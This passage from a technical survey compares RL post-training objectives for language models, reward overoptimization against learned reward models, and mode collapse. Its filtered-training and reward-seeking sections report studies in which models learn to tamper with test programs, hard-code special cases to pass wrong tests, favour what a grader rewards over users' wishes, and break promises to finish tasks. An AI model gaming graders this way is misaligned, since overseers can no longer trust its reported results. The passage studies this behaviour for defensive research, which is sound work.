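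Subtracting the mean reward also gives every answer to an all-wrong prompt an advantage of zero, yet it did not improve reward. This result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. Ignoring these prompts is therefore not enough to explain why GRPO outperforms REINFORCE.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, separate two questions that most comparisons mix together: which prompts get more weight, and how strongly wrong answers count against correct ones. They trained models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming and software engineering, and found that equal total weight on correct and wrong answers was the safest starting point. Extra weight on wrong answers helped only when entropy was collapsing. Their 7-billion-parameter runs multiplied the weight of wrong answers by two or more, while the 32-billion-parameter run needed a factor of only 1.25. RAFT++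 trailed GRPO by more on Llama than on Qwen, which fits this pattern, though it is only one comparison.

### Does the choice of function matter?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function to p. If a model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly every time, p, arcsin √p and ln p all have the same optimum. They compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to asking whether log loss or hinge loss is better for classification, when both give similar classifiers with enough data. Tajwar and colleagues, however, report large differences between these objectives and conclude that some supposed limits of reinforcement learning come from the choice of objective.

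The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Davis and Recht's argument is about the optimum, and they acknowledge that the function may affect how training reaches it and that its effects across many prompts are hard to predict. The experiments by Tajwar and colleagues measure models that have not reached the optimum. On GSM8K, even after 50 passes, RLOO and GRPO had pushed most training problems toward success rates of 0 or 1, and the problems near 0 had hardly any correct answers to learn from.

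The number of samples explains part of the difference between experiments. Xiong and colleagues drew four answers per prompt, so GRPO's weights were nearly flat and its objective was close to that of REINFORCE. The largest gaps in the MaxRL experiments came with 128 samples or more. The starting success rate also matters. Among prompts with success rates between 30% and 70%, the weights under ln p differ by a factor of at most 2.3. The image classifier started at a success rate of 0.1%, where the weight under ln p is 1,000.

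The objectives differ more fundamentally when improving on some prompts means doing worse on others, because they then no longer share an optimum. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as changing the probabilities of solution strategies that all prompts share. It proves that once the strategies have specialized, every update that raises average pass@1 lowers the success rate on some prompt.

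A small example shows the effect. Suppose one strategy solves prompt 1 with probability 0.9 and never solves prompt 2, while another solves prompt 2 with probability 0.3 and never solves prompt 1. The model must use the same mixture of the two for both prompts. The best mixture depends on the objective:

| Objective | Use of the first strategy | Success on prompt 1 | Success on prompt 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
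|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| arcsin √p | 95% | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| ln p | 50% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

Using the logarithm lowers the average accuracy of single answers (pass@1) by a third and nearly doubles the chance of a correct answer among 16 (pass@16). That tradeoff is bad for a chat product that shows one answer but good for a system that can check many attempts.

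Training on one real prompt can also improve results on others. In a software engineering run by Decugis and colleagues, pass@1 rose from 44% to 77% on tasks the model had never trained on, and from 44% to 74% on its training tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from transferable skills, and prompts that the objective gives little weight can still benefit. The objective still affected which tasks improved most. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation improved easy tasks more than hard ones, while MaxRL improved them more evenly. On a programming benchmark, the best pass@100 came from weights whose combined push was largest at success rates between 0.25 and 0.4. With stronger emphasis on the hardest prompts, noise made up more of each update.

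A direct test would train the same model separately with each objective, on the same prompts, until its success rates stopped changing, with the learning rate tuned for each objective. It would vary the number of answers per prompt and the share of hard prompts, and report pass@1 and pass@k. If the differences between objectives vanished as success rates on the training prompts approached 1, the choice of objective would affect only how fast the model learned. If they remained, either the prompts would be competing for the model's capacity or the path training took would have affected what the model learned.

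## Reward overoptimization: what each method does with an imperfect reward model

The comparison of right-or-wrong objectives assumed an error-free checker. A learned reward model makes errors, so optimizing its score also increases the share of answers it scores too highly. At first, the gains from better answers outweigh this harm. Reward overoptimization begins when the harm outweighs the gains, and true quality falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

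### True quality in the worked example

The only error in the example is D, a worthless answer with the highest score.

| Setting | Probability of D | Mean proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.73 | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.62 |
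| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.73 | 0.26 |

The three tilted rows also show the results of one, two and four exact rounds of reward-weighted regression at β = 1, because k rounds divide the temperature by k.

Best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, reaches a maximum true quality of 0.84 at n = 7, while the tilted distribution reaches only 0.63, at β ≈ 0.59. D scores as far above B as B scores above A, so any β small enough to remove most of the A's also greatly raises the probability of D relative to B.

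A smaller error would favor the tilted distribution. If D's score were 1.1 instead of 2, best-of-n would return D just as often, because D would still rank first, but the tilted distribution would reach a true quality of 0.91 at β = 0.2. Best-of-n is therefore safer when the reward model makes a few very large errors, and tilting is safer when it ranks bad answers slightly above good ones.

Filtering and the unpenalized policy gradient can do better than the other two methods, but only with the right setting. Filtering at a threshold of 1 and stopping the policy gradient at step 32 both give a true quality of 0.95. Filtering at a threshold of 2 or running the policy gradient much longer gives a true quality of zero.

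### How much each method can raise an overrated answer

The harm from a rare, overrated answer depends on how much a method can multiply its probability.

The multiplier is at most n for best-of-n, and 1/a for one round of filtering at a fixed threshold, where a is the acceptance probability. For the tilted distribution it is exp(r/β)/Z, which grows exponentially with the score. An unpenalized policy gradient puts no limit on the multiplier, except that probabilities cannot exceed 1.

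| Method | Limit on the multiplier | Multiplier for D in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n | 3.9 at n = 4 |
| One round of filtering | 1/a | 2.5 at a threshold of 1, 50 at a threshold of 2 |
| Tilting, or one round of exponential weighting | exp(r/β)/Z | 4.1 at β = 1, 37 at β = 0.25 |
| Unpenalized policy gradient | None | 50 in the limit |

Repetition compounds these limits. For example, k rounds of training on best-of-n winners allow a factor of n^k.

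The methods differ much more on rarer answers with more extreme scores. Suppose a fifth answer, E, has a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken score of 20. Best-of-4 returns E at most four times in a million, and a filter that accepts 40% of answers raises its probability to 2.5 in a million. The tilted distribution at β = 1 gives E a probability of 99.6%.

A real training run would not jump to E, because it gets no signal from E's score until it samples E, which takes about a million draws from the reference model. But E may be an extreme case of something common, such as padding an answer with confident phrases. Training can then reinforce mild padding first, which makes heavier padding easier to sample, so the final exploit's probability under the reference model is a poor predictor of how long training will take to reach it.

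The multiplier M also limits the proxy reward's average error. If no answer becomes more than M times as likely, the mean size of the reward error under the new policy is at most M times its mean size under the reference model. In the example, the mean size is 0.04 under the reference model and 0.155 under best-of-4, just below the limit of 0.16. A reward model that is accurate on the reference model's samples therefore stays accurate on average under light optimization, but this guarantee weakens as M grows.

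### The gold-model experiment

Measuring true quality with human ratings at every stage of optimization is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a large reward model stand in for people:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. They called it the gold model.
2. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher.
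3. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, keeping 10% of the pairs for validation.
4. They optimized a language model against each proxy, with either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

Most runs used a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, and PPO had no KL penalty except in one set of tests. In both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of KL(π || π0). The gain in gold score followed two simple curves, with constants s and t fitted separately for each method and reward model:

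- Best-of-n: d(s − t·d)
- PPO: d(s − t·ln d)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | s/(2t) | exp(s/t − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | s²/(4t) | t·exp(s/t − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The PPO formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then found that it held up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

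Larger proxy models had a smaller t, so the gold score peaked at a larger KL and reached a higher value. More reward model training data also helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, so it did not exploit the proxy any sooner.

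Simple noise in the reward cannot produce such a fall. If true quality and the noise are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true quality on average, so the expected gain never turns negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the length at which they stop improving.

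Collecting new labels as the policy changes should therefore help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k stages, with a new reward model for each, would add t·d·ln k to the final gold score. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that the constants stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up.

Because the proxy models imitate the gold model, the experiment cannot show what happens when the labels themselves differ from what people want.

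### Equal KL is not equal optimization

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and it overoptimized at a much larger KL. This does not make PPO safer, because its KL can also grow much faster. The KL of best-of-n grows roughly with ln n, since every answer still comes from the original model. Each PPO update starts from the last one, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

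Much of a policy's movement away from the reference model can be unrelated to reward. In the worked example, a policy that always answers B is 1.20 nats from the reference model, while one that answers B and C in their original ratio is 0.97 nats away. Both have a true quality of 1, so the extra 0.23 nats don't improve quality. Many small changes of wording in a long answer can likewise add up to several nats without improving it. A small, targeted change can also do great harm at a low KL.

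When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score later reached a higher peak. Developers should therefore compare methods by true quality, either at each method's best setting or at equal proxy reward, and use KL only to compare runs of the same method.

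Surprisingly, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that PPO could reach at a given KL, but not the gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, because training settled at a lower KL with the same gold score that an unpenalized run had at that KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Still, it suggests that a developer who can measure true quality during training may lose little by relying on early stopping instead of a KL penalty.

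Later experiments have reproduced the rise and fall for best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxy models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model, adding 25% label noise in some runs. They scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Stopping at the right n, or softening the selection, avoided the decline. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was to use the reference model unchanged.

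Aminian and colleagues also found that output quality fell at large n for a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model when the reward model was weak. They used another language model to judge true quality.

### Coverage and the limits of best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good an answer any method can guarantee when it can only draw answers from π0 and score them with an imperfect reward model. Their guarantee depends on two quantities. The first is the reward model's mean squared error on samples from π0, written ε². The second is coverage, which measures how well π0 already produces the answers of a better policy π*:

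C = E_π*[ π*(y)/π0(y) ]

A smaller C is better. In the example, the policy that gives B and C in their original ratio has C = 1/0.38 ≈ 2.6, and ε² is 0.02 × 2² = 0.08.

The same quantity controls how much the reward error can mislead a policy. For any policy π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[ |error| ] ≤ √( E_π[π/π0] · ε² )

Best-of-n multiplies no probability by more than n, so the right-hand side is at most √(n·ε²). This is the cost of searching through many answers. The benefit is a better chance of drawing a good one, and the shortfall from drawing too few shrinks roughly in proportion to C/n. The total shortfall in true quality relative to π* is therefore at most about

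C/n + √(n·ε²)

up to constants and logarithms. The first term falls with n and the second rises. Huang and colleagues prove that the rise is real, since there are problems on which best-of-n gets worse in this way as n grows.

They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below about √(C·ε²), however much computation it uses. Best-of-n does not always reach this limit, because raising n to find rare good answers also makes the sample more likely to include rare overrated ones. Even with the best n, its shortfall can shrink only as ε^(2/3) instead of ε. At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that means a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

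The method that Huang and colleagues propose, inference-time pessimism, separates the two jobs. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large probability ratios more severely. The resulting target is

π(y) = π0(y) · max(0, r(y) − λ)/β

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier now grows in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially. To sample from this target, a program estimates λ from n answers, then draws further answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. Once n is large enough, more draws bring the output closer to the same target, so they cannot push quality below the guaranteed level.

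In the example, the best β for this target is 0.42, where λ is zero and each multiplier is proportional to the reward. The resulting distribution is the same as one round of reward-weighted regression with raw rewards, and its true quality is 0.90, compared with a maximum of 0.63 for the tilted distribution. The β values for the two distributions are not comparable because they belong to different penalties. A very small β still fails with this target, and at β = 0.02 the output is always D.

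The experiments drew up to 8,192 answers per question from the Phi-3-Mini model. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over a single answer, with four reward models of increasing size:

| Task and method | 1.4B | 2B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimism | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
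| MATH, pessimism | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

Pessimism helped most where best-of-n substantially hurt performance, as with the smallest reward model on GSM8K. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favors pessimism, because it uses the best β for each case but the largest n for best-of-n. A developer who could tune n would see a smaller gap.

Aminian and colleagues prove a bound for best-of-n that does not keep growing with n, but it depends on the reward model's largest error on any answer instead of its average error. The bound for soft best-of-n has a smaller error term plus an extra term proportional to β. Soft best-of-n can therefore have the better bound when the worst errors are much larger than typical ones, while ordinary best-of-n has the better bound when the reward model is accurate.

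### When a KL penalty cannot help

A KL penalty works by lowering the objective for policies that are far from π0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this fails if extreme reward errors are common enough. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and consider how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

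Suppose an answer from π0 scores above x with probability 1/x². Now take a policy that behaves like π0 except that it gives answers scoring above x a total probability of 10/x. These answers add at least 10 to the mean reward, since each scores more than x. The policy's KL divergence from π0 is about (10/x) ln(10x). At x = 10,000, the policy differs from π0 on only one answer in a thousand, and the divergence is about 0.01 nats. At x = 1,000,000, it is about 0.00015 nats. A policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high mean reward with almost no KL divergence, while its true quality stays about the same as π0's.

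If the chance of scoring above x were exp(−x), the same maneuver would add about 10 nats of KL divergence however large x was, and the penalty would work as intended. With a heavy tail, Z is infinite for every β, so the tilted distribution does not exist.

Strict filtering has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues study filtering that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the reward model's errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the kept answers returns to that of the reference model, because almost every extreme score results from error. If the errors have a light enough tail and true quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps rising.

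Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two of them, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and most of the results looked close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score as highly as possible. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. But ordinary overoptimization can still happen when tails are light. The guarantees also assume that errors are independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. A developer can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward.

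Another remedy is to change the reward model instead of the optimizer. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a trained reward model to lower the scores of the answers that best-of-n selects with it, relative to those of a reference policy. The reward model must still predict the human comparisons in its training data, which prevents it from lowering every score. On a summarization task, best-of-n with this reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. PPO with this reward model and no KL penalty also performed well, even though the policy moved far from the original model. In that experiment, a large KL was harmless once the reward model no longer overrated distant answers.

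### Evidence on filtered and weighted training

Gao and colleagues tested only best-of-n and PPO, and left other optimization methods for future work. The predictions above for filtering and reward weighting are exact calculations that assume the model fits each round's target perfectly. Two experiments bear on filtered training more directly, but neither measures how true quality changes as the filter gets stricter or the rounds accumulate, and neither uses reward weights.

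Wang (2026) studies errors that get through the filter. In the Countdown-Code environment, a model can either solve an arithmetic task or tamper with the program that tests its solution. The test result is the proxy reward, and mathematical correctness is the true one. Supervised fine-tuning taught models to tamper even when only a small fraction of the training examples contained tampering. This is a risk for rejection sampling fine-tuning, because a filter based only on the test result accepts successful tampering.

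A filter can also pass only good outcomes and still teach the wrong habit. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. A hack was a solution with a special case written to pass the wrong test. The experiment had four steps:

1. They sampled solutions with an instruction that encouraged hacking, which produced hacks 28% of the time.
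2. They kept only honest solutions, choosing from ten samples per problem and checking the result by hand.
3. They trained one model on the 146 remaining examples with the original instruction, and another with the encouragement removed.
4. They measured hacking on new problems of the same kind.

The model trained with the original instruction hacked less than before, but the one trained without it hacked more, even though every final answer in its training data was honest. Azarbal and colleagues point to the reasoning that came before the answers. About half of the examples mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Training reinforced this reasoning along with the honest code.

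The result is consistent with the earlier account of rejection sampling. An ordinary round uses the same prompt for sampling and training, and in that condition hacking fell, as the theory predicts. When the prompt changes between the two steps, the target is no longer the model's own behavior conditioned on passing, so the limit of 1/a no longer applies. The effect also depended on the starting model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after training on the same altered data, though still more than after training with the original instruction. It is therefore worth filtering the reasoning as well as the result, especially when a special prompt helped produce the samples.

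### When training teaches a model to please the grader

The language models in Gao and colleagues' experiment had no information that a reward model was scoring them. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop holding for models capable enough to manipulate the score deliberately. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured an early form of this manipulation, reward-seeking, which they define as choosing behavior according to what the model believes its grader rewards.

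To measure it, they trained two copies of a model, one on each of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and the user or developer wanted the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy writes code the way its supposed grader prefers, the model puts the grader first. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the style.

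They applied this test to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap grew from early to late stages, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The late model was also more willing to break an explicit promise when the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost.

The run did not include a model trained by filtering or reward weighting, so it does not show that policy gradients are worse in this respect. Any method that keeps reinforcing high-scoring samples could favor the same habit. Best-of-n cannot create the habit because it does not change the weights, but it can select for the habit if the original model already has it.

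### Finding the turning point

A developer cannot find the turning point from the proxy reward alone, since by definition it is still rising there. The developer also needs to measure quality another way, such as with human ratings, hidden tests or a stronger reward model, at several settings.

For best-of-n, one pool of N answers to a prompt is enough to estimate the whole curve. Each answer gets a proxy score and a true rating, and the answers are sorted from lowest to highest proxy score. The answer in position i has the highest proxy score in a random group of n with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n answers from N. The estimate of true quality at that n is the sum of the true ratings, each multiplied by this probability. For the batch A, A, B, D, the estimates are 0.25, 0.33, 0.25 and 0 for n = 1 to 4. They peak at n = 2 only because the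 pool is tiny, and the real peak is at n = 7. In practice, the estimates need large pools and an average over many prompts.

For the tilted distribution, there is a test that needs only the current policy. If λ stands for 1/β, then

d E_π[quality]/dλ = Cov_π(quality, reward)

where the covariance is over the policy's own answers. More optimization helps as long as the answers with higher proxy scores are also better on average. In the example, the covariance is 0.15 at β = 1, zero at β ≈ 0.59, where true quality peaks, and −0.19 at β = 0.25. For policy-gradient training the rule is only a guide, because a gradient step does not move exactly along the tilted distributions. It still works well in the example, where the covariance is close to zero at step 32.

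Khalaf and colleagues derive similar conditions for methods that select among samples. For best-of-n, true quality peaks at the n where its covariance with the logarithm of the proxy score's percentile is zero. Their program, HedgeTune, solves these conditions using a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. A developer can therefore calibrate n or the softness of the selection once, then use only the proxy.

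Their theorem is that true quality has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this needs a further condition. Suppose answers are good if their proxy scores lie between the 50th and 70th percentiles or above the 99th, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-n then has a true quality of 0.21 at n = 1, 0.26 at n = 2, 0.12 at n = 10 and 0.63 at n = 100. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Without evidence for that, a developer should check a wide range of settings before concluding that a decline is final.

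Small differences near the peak take many ratings to detect. To distinguish a true quality of 0.84 from 0.79 by two standard errors, a developer needs about 480 independent right-or-wrong ratings at each setting. Fitting a curve reduces the number of settings to test. In Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, the gain divided by d falls linearly as d increases, and the gain peaks at half the value of d where that ratio reaches zero. If the formula holds for the reward model being used, a few measurements at small n can therefore suggest where the peak will be.

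The equivalent in training is to save checkpoints regularly, rate fresh samples from each, and keep the highest-rated checkpoint instead of the last. The average rating can hide prompts that have already passed their turning points, so it helps to rate samples from different kinds of prompts separately. A reward-seeking model is a harder problem because it may also do well on any test it recognizes as graded. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend checking checkpoints for reward-seeking during training.

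## Mode collapse: how each method loses diversity

A developer can detect reward overoptimization by measuring true quality, which falls, but this may not reveal mode collapse, which can leave quality unchanged. In the worked example, a policy that always answers B has a true quality of 1, and so does one that mixes B and C. The difference matters to someone who wants several ideas, plans to draw many answers and choose among them, or may later discover that B does not work.

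C can disappear for three reasons. The target distribution may give it little probability, the gradient steps may favor B on the way to the target, or C may be missing from the samples by chance. These causes need different remedies and affect the four methods to different degrees.

### What the target does to B and C

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether even a perfectly trained policy would be diverse. Dividing one probability by another in the tilted distribution cancels Z and leaves

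π*(B)/π*(C) = [π0(B)/π0(C)] · exp((r(B) − r(C))/β)

B and C have the same reward, so the exponential equals 1 and their ratio stays at 3.75 for every β. The ratio is also 3.75 in the exact best-of-n, weighted and filtered solutions. None of these targets makes C, the rarer good answer, more or less common relative to B.

GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. By that definition, a target distribution that inherits an imbalance from the reference model has collapsed. But if "collapse" means a loss of diversity, the target has not collapsed here, because its correct answers are as varied as the reference model's.

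Their argument is stronger when rewards differ slightly, as they nearly always do with a learned reward model. If two answers are equally likely under π0, a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-scoring one exp(100) times as likely, a factor of more than 2.6 × 10^43. The next table gives the ratio of B to C in the example if the reward model scores C slightly below B:

| Target | C scores 0.99 | C scores 0.90 |
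|---|---|---|
| Filter at a threshold of 0.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Tilted, β = 0.1 | 4.1 | 10 |
| Tilted, β = 0.01 | 10 | 83,000 |
| Best-of-4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Best-of-16 | 400 | 400 |

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers, which limited the damage from D's inflated score. But relying on the ranking hurts diversity, because a meaningless score gap of 0.01 reduces it as much as a real difference in quality. The threshold filter ignores score differences between answers that pass.

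The ratio formula also gives the extra reward that would make C as likely as B: β ln 3.75, or 1.32β. GX-Chen and colleagues turn this into a remedy called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA):

1. Set a threshold above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers in the batch, take the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β ln[π0(z)/π0(y)], and leave the other rewards alone.

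The new reward cancels π0(y) in the tilted distribution, so every good answer gets the same probability. With a perfect checker, B and C become equally likely. With the faulty proxy reward and a threshold of 1, D also counts as good and gets the same probability as B and C. At β = 1, this raises D's probability from 0.08 to 0.27. At β = 0.1, D's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.33 because MARA ignores how far D's score exceeds B's.

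In a simple test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for either answer. With ordinary KL-regularized training, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually "1", which the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often, with similar reward.

The target cannot fully explain this collapse, so something in the training process must have contributed. Because the rewards are equal, the exact optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, and runs that settled on 2 moved away from that ratio.

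MARA's results on open-ended chat were less clear. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with MARA averaged 4.14 or 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, compared with 3.96 with GRPO and 4.01 before training, with standard errors of about 0.25. By a measure based on meaning, every trained model was less diverse than the untrained one.

### Does reverse KL cause the collapse?

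When a model cannot match its target, reverse KL favors settling on one peak of the target (mode seeking), while forward KL favors covering all of them, as Levine's single-peaked policy showed. This difference is a common explanation for mode collapse, but it doesn't apply to a model that can match its target, because both divergences then have the same optimum, where both are zero. GX-Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that had a separate probability for each outcome, which recovered both peaks of a target under either divergence.

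The direction of the penalty is separate from the direction of the fit. As with K3 in the loss, penalizing KL(π0 || π) changes the target, and the resulting gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. The new optimum is π0 multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward, so B and C still keep their 3.75-to-1 ratio.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute mode collapse to reverse KL. Their method, DMPO, adds a term to GRPO that compares two distributions over each group of sampled answers. One is proportional to exponentiated reward, and the other comes from the policy's average log-probability per token. On a set of hard optimization puzzles, DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of how close its solutions came to the best known ones, against 40.1% for GRPO.

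This gain does not show that the direction of KL was the problem, because the added term minimizes squared error, not forward KL. The term also changes the target by giving equally rewarded answers in a group equal shares, whatever their original ratio.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* offers a more relevant test. It keeps the target fixed, as the reference model filtered for correct answers, and varies the divergence between forward and reverse KL. In formal theorem proving, varying the divergence controlled the tradeoff between precision and coverage, and the method covered more theorems than any earlier method. The KL direction can therefore matter in practice, because real training does not reach the target exactly.

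### Why gradient steps favor the common answer

In the toy policy with one logit z per answer, a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With a perfect checker and success rate p, the gradient of p for a correct answer i is

∂p/∂z_i = π_i (1 − p)

A step of size η therefore changes the log of the ratio of B to C by

Δ ln(π_B/π_C) = η (π_B − π_C)(1 − p)

This is positive whenever B is more likely than C, which is why B gained faster in the single gradient step described earlier. The gradient of ln p is the same expression divided by p, so it also widens the gap. For one step of size 1 from π0, the ratio rises from 3.75 to 4.3 when the objective is p and to 5.4 when it is ln p. The logarithm only takes a longer step in the same direction, so with very small steps, the two objectives produce the same ratio at any given success rate:

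| Success rate | B to C, very small gradient steps | B to C, full refit to the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 (start) | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0.90 | 12 | |
| 0.99 | 48 | |
| 0.999 | 200 | |
| 1 | No limit | 3.75 |

The full refit begins with the same step as ln p, because its gradient for a correct answer is initially π_i/p − π_i. But it keeps the first term, the answer's share of the filtered samples, fixed. B's gradient shrinks as B approaches its share of 0.79, while C keeps rising toward 0.21. In steps of size 1, the ratio of B to C peaks at about 6.5 after three steps and then falls back toward 3.75. Diversity therefore depends on how long rejection sampling fine-tuning trains on each set of samples. Taking one step per set favors B, as REINFORCE does, while a full fit preserves the ratio.

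Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for any rewards, the log ratio of the probabilities π_i and π_j of two outcomes changes at the rate π_i a_i − π_j a_j, where a_i and a_j are the outcomes' advantages. They conclude that maximizing expected reward makes collapse inevitable, and that KL penalties and entropy bonuses only oppose it.

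The collapse comes from combining the expected-reward objective with ordinary gradient steps on a softmax, not from the objective alone. An update that multiplies each probability by exp(ηr) and rescales also increases expected reward, but it keeps equally rewarded answers in their original ratio. Exact reward-weighted regression makes this update. With a KL penalty, exact training on the penalized objective eventually returns B and C to a ratio of 3.75 to 1. A weak penalty does this slowly, which may be why it failed to prevent collapse in the "1 or 2" test.

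*Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, by Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), extends the analysis to chains of reasoning steps. In a simple softmax model, REINFORCE, RAFT, PPO and GRPO without a KL penalty all eventually drive the probability of rare correct chains close to zero. The result for RAFT assumes that the gradient also accounts for how the policy changes the samples. Ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning treats each set of samples as fixed, so the result does not cover a full refit. Bu and colleagues prove that adding a KL penalty or leaving out easy questions helps preserve the rare chains.

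The remedy from Sinha and colleagues divides each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in its group. This cancels the advantage of being common, so the policy settles on giving each answer a probability proportional to its reward. In the example, a policy trained with a perfect checker would give B and C a probability of one half each. If trained with the faulty proxy, it would give B and C one quarter each and D one half.

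They tested the method on problems with a known, finite set of valid answers and measured how many of these the trained model found:

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D shapes | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Finding logical rules | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the method has to recognize when two samples are the same answer, which is easy for a causal graph and hard for an essay. It also needs enough samples to estimate frequencies. On the causal task, it found only 17.6% of the valid answers with groups of four samples.

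*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) instead adds a penalty that pushes the correct answers toward equal probability. Lochab et al. argue that this is the safest distribution if some correct answers may later stop working. If B became unacceptable, a policy refitted to the correct answers would succeed 21% of the time, while an even split would succeed half the time. On mathematics benchmarks with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the method raised pass@64 by up to 10 percentage points and kept pass@1 competitive.

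An equal split depends on what counts as one answer. If C can be worded in ten ways and B in only one, giving every wording the same probability makes C's method ten times as likely as B's. MARA works with individual texts, so it has this problem.

### Losing an answer by chance

A full refit preserves the ratio only if the samples do. Suppose a round keeps M correct answers to a prompt and the new model reproduces their proportions exactly. Let x be C's share of the correct answers, which is 0.21 at the start. The number of C's among the M samples follows a binomial distribution, so the new share x′ has

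E[x′] = x and Var(x′) = x(1 − x)/M

On average, C neither gains nor loses. But the next round starts from x′, so the errors accumulate. The chance that two random correct answers differ is 2x(1 − x), and after one round its expected value is

E[2x′(1 − x′)] = 2x(1 − x)(1 − 1/M)

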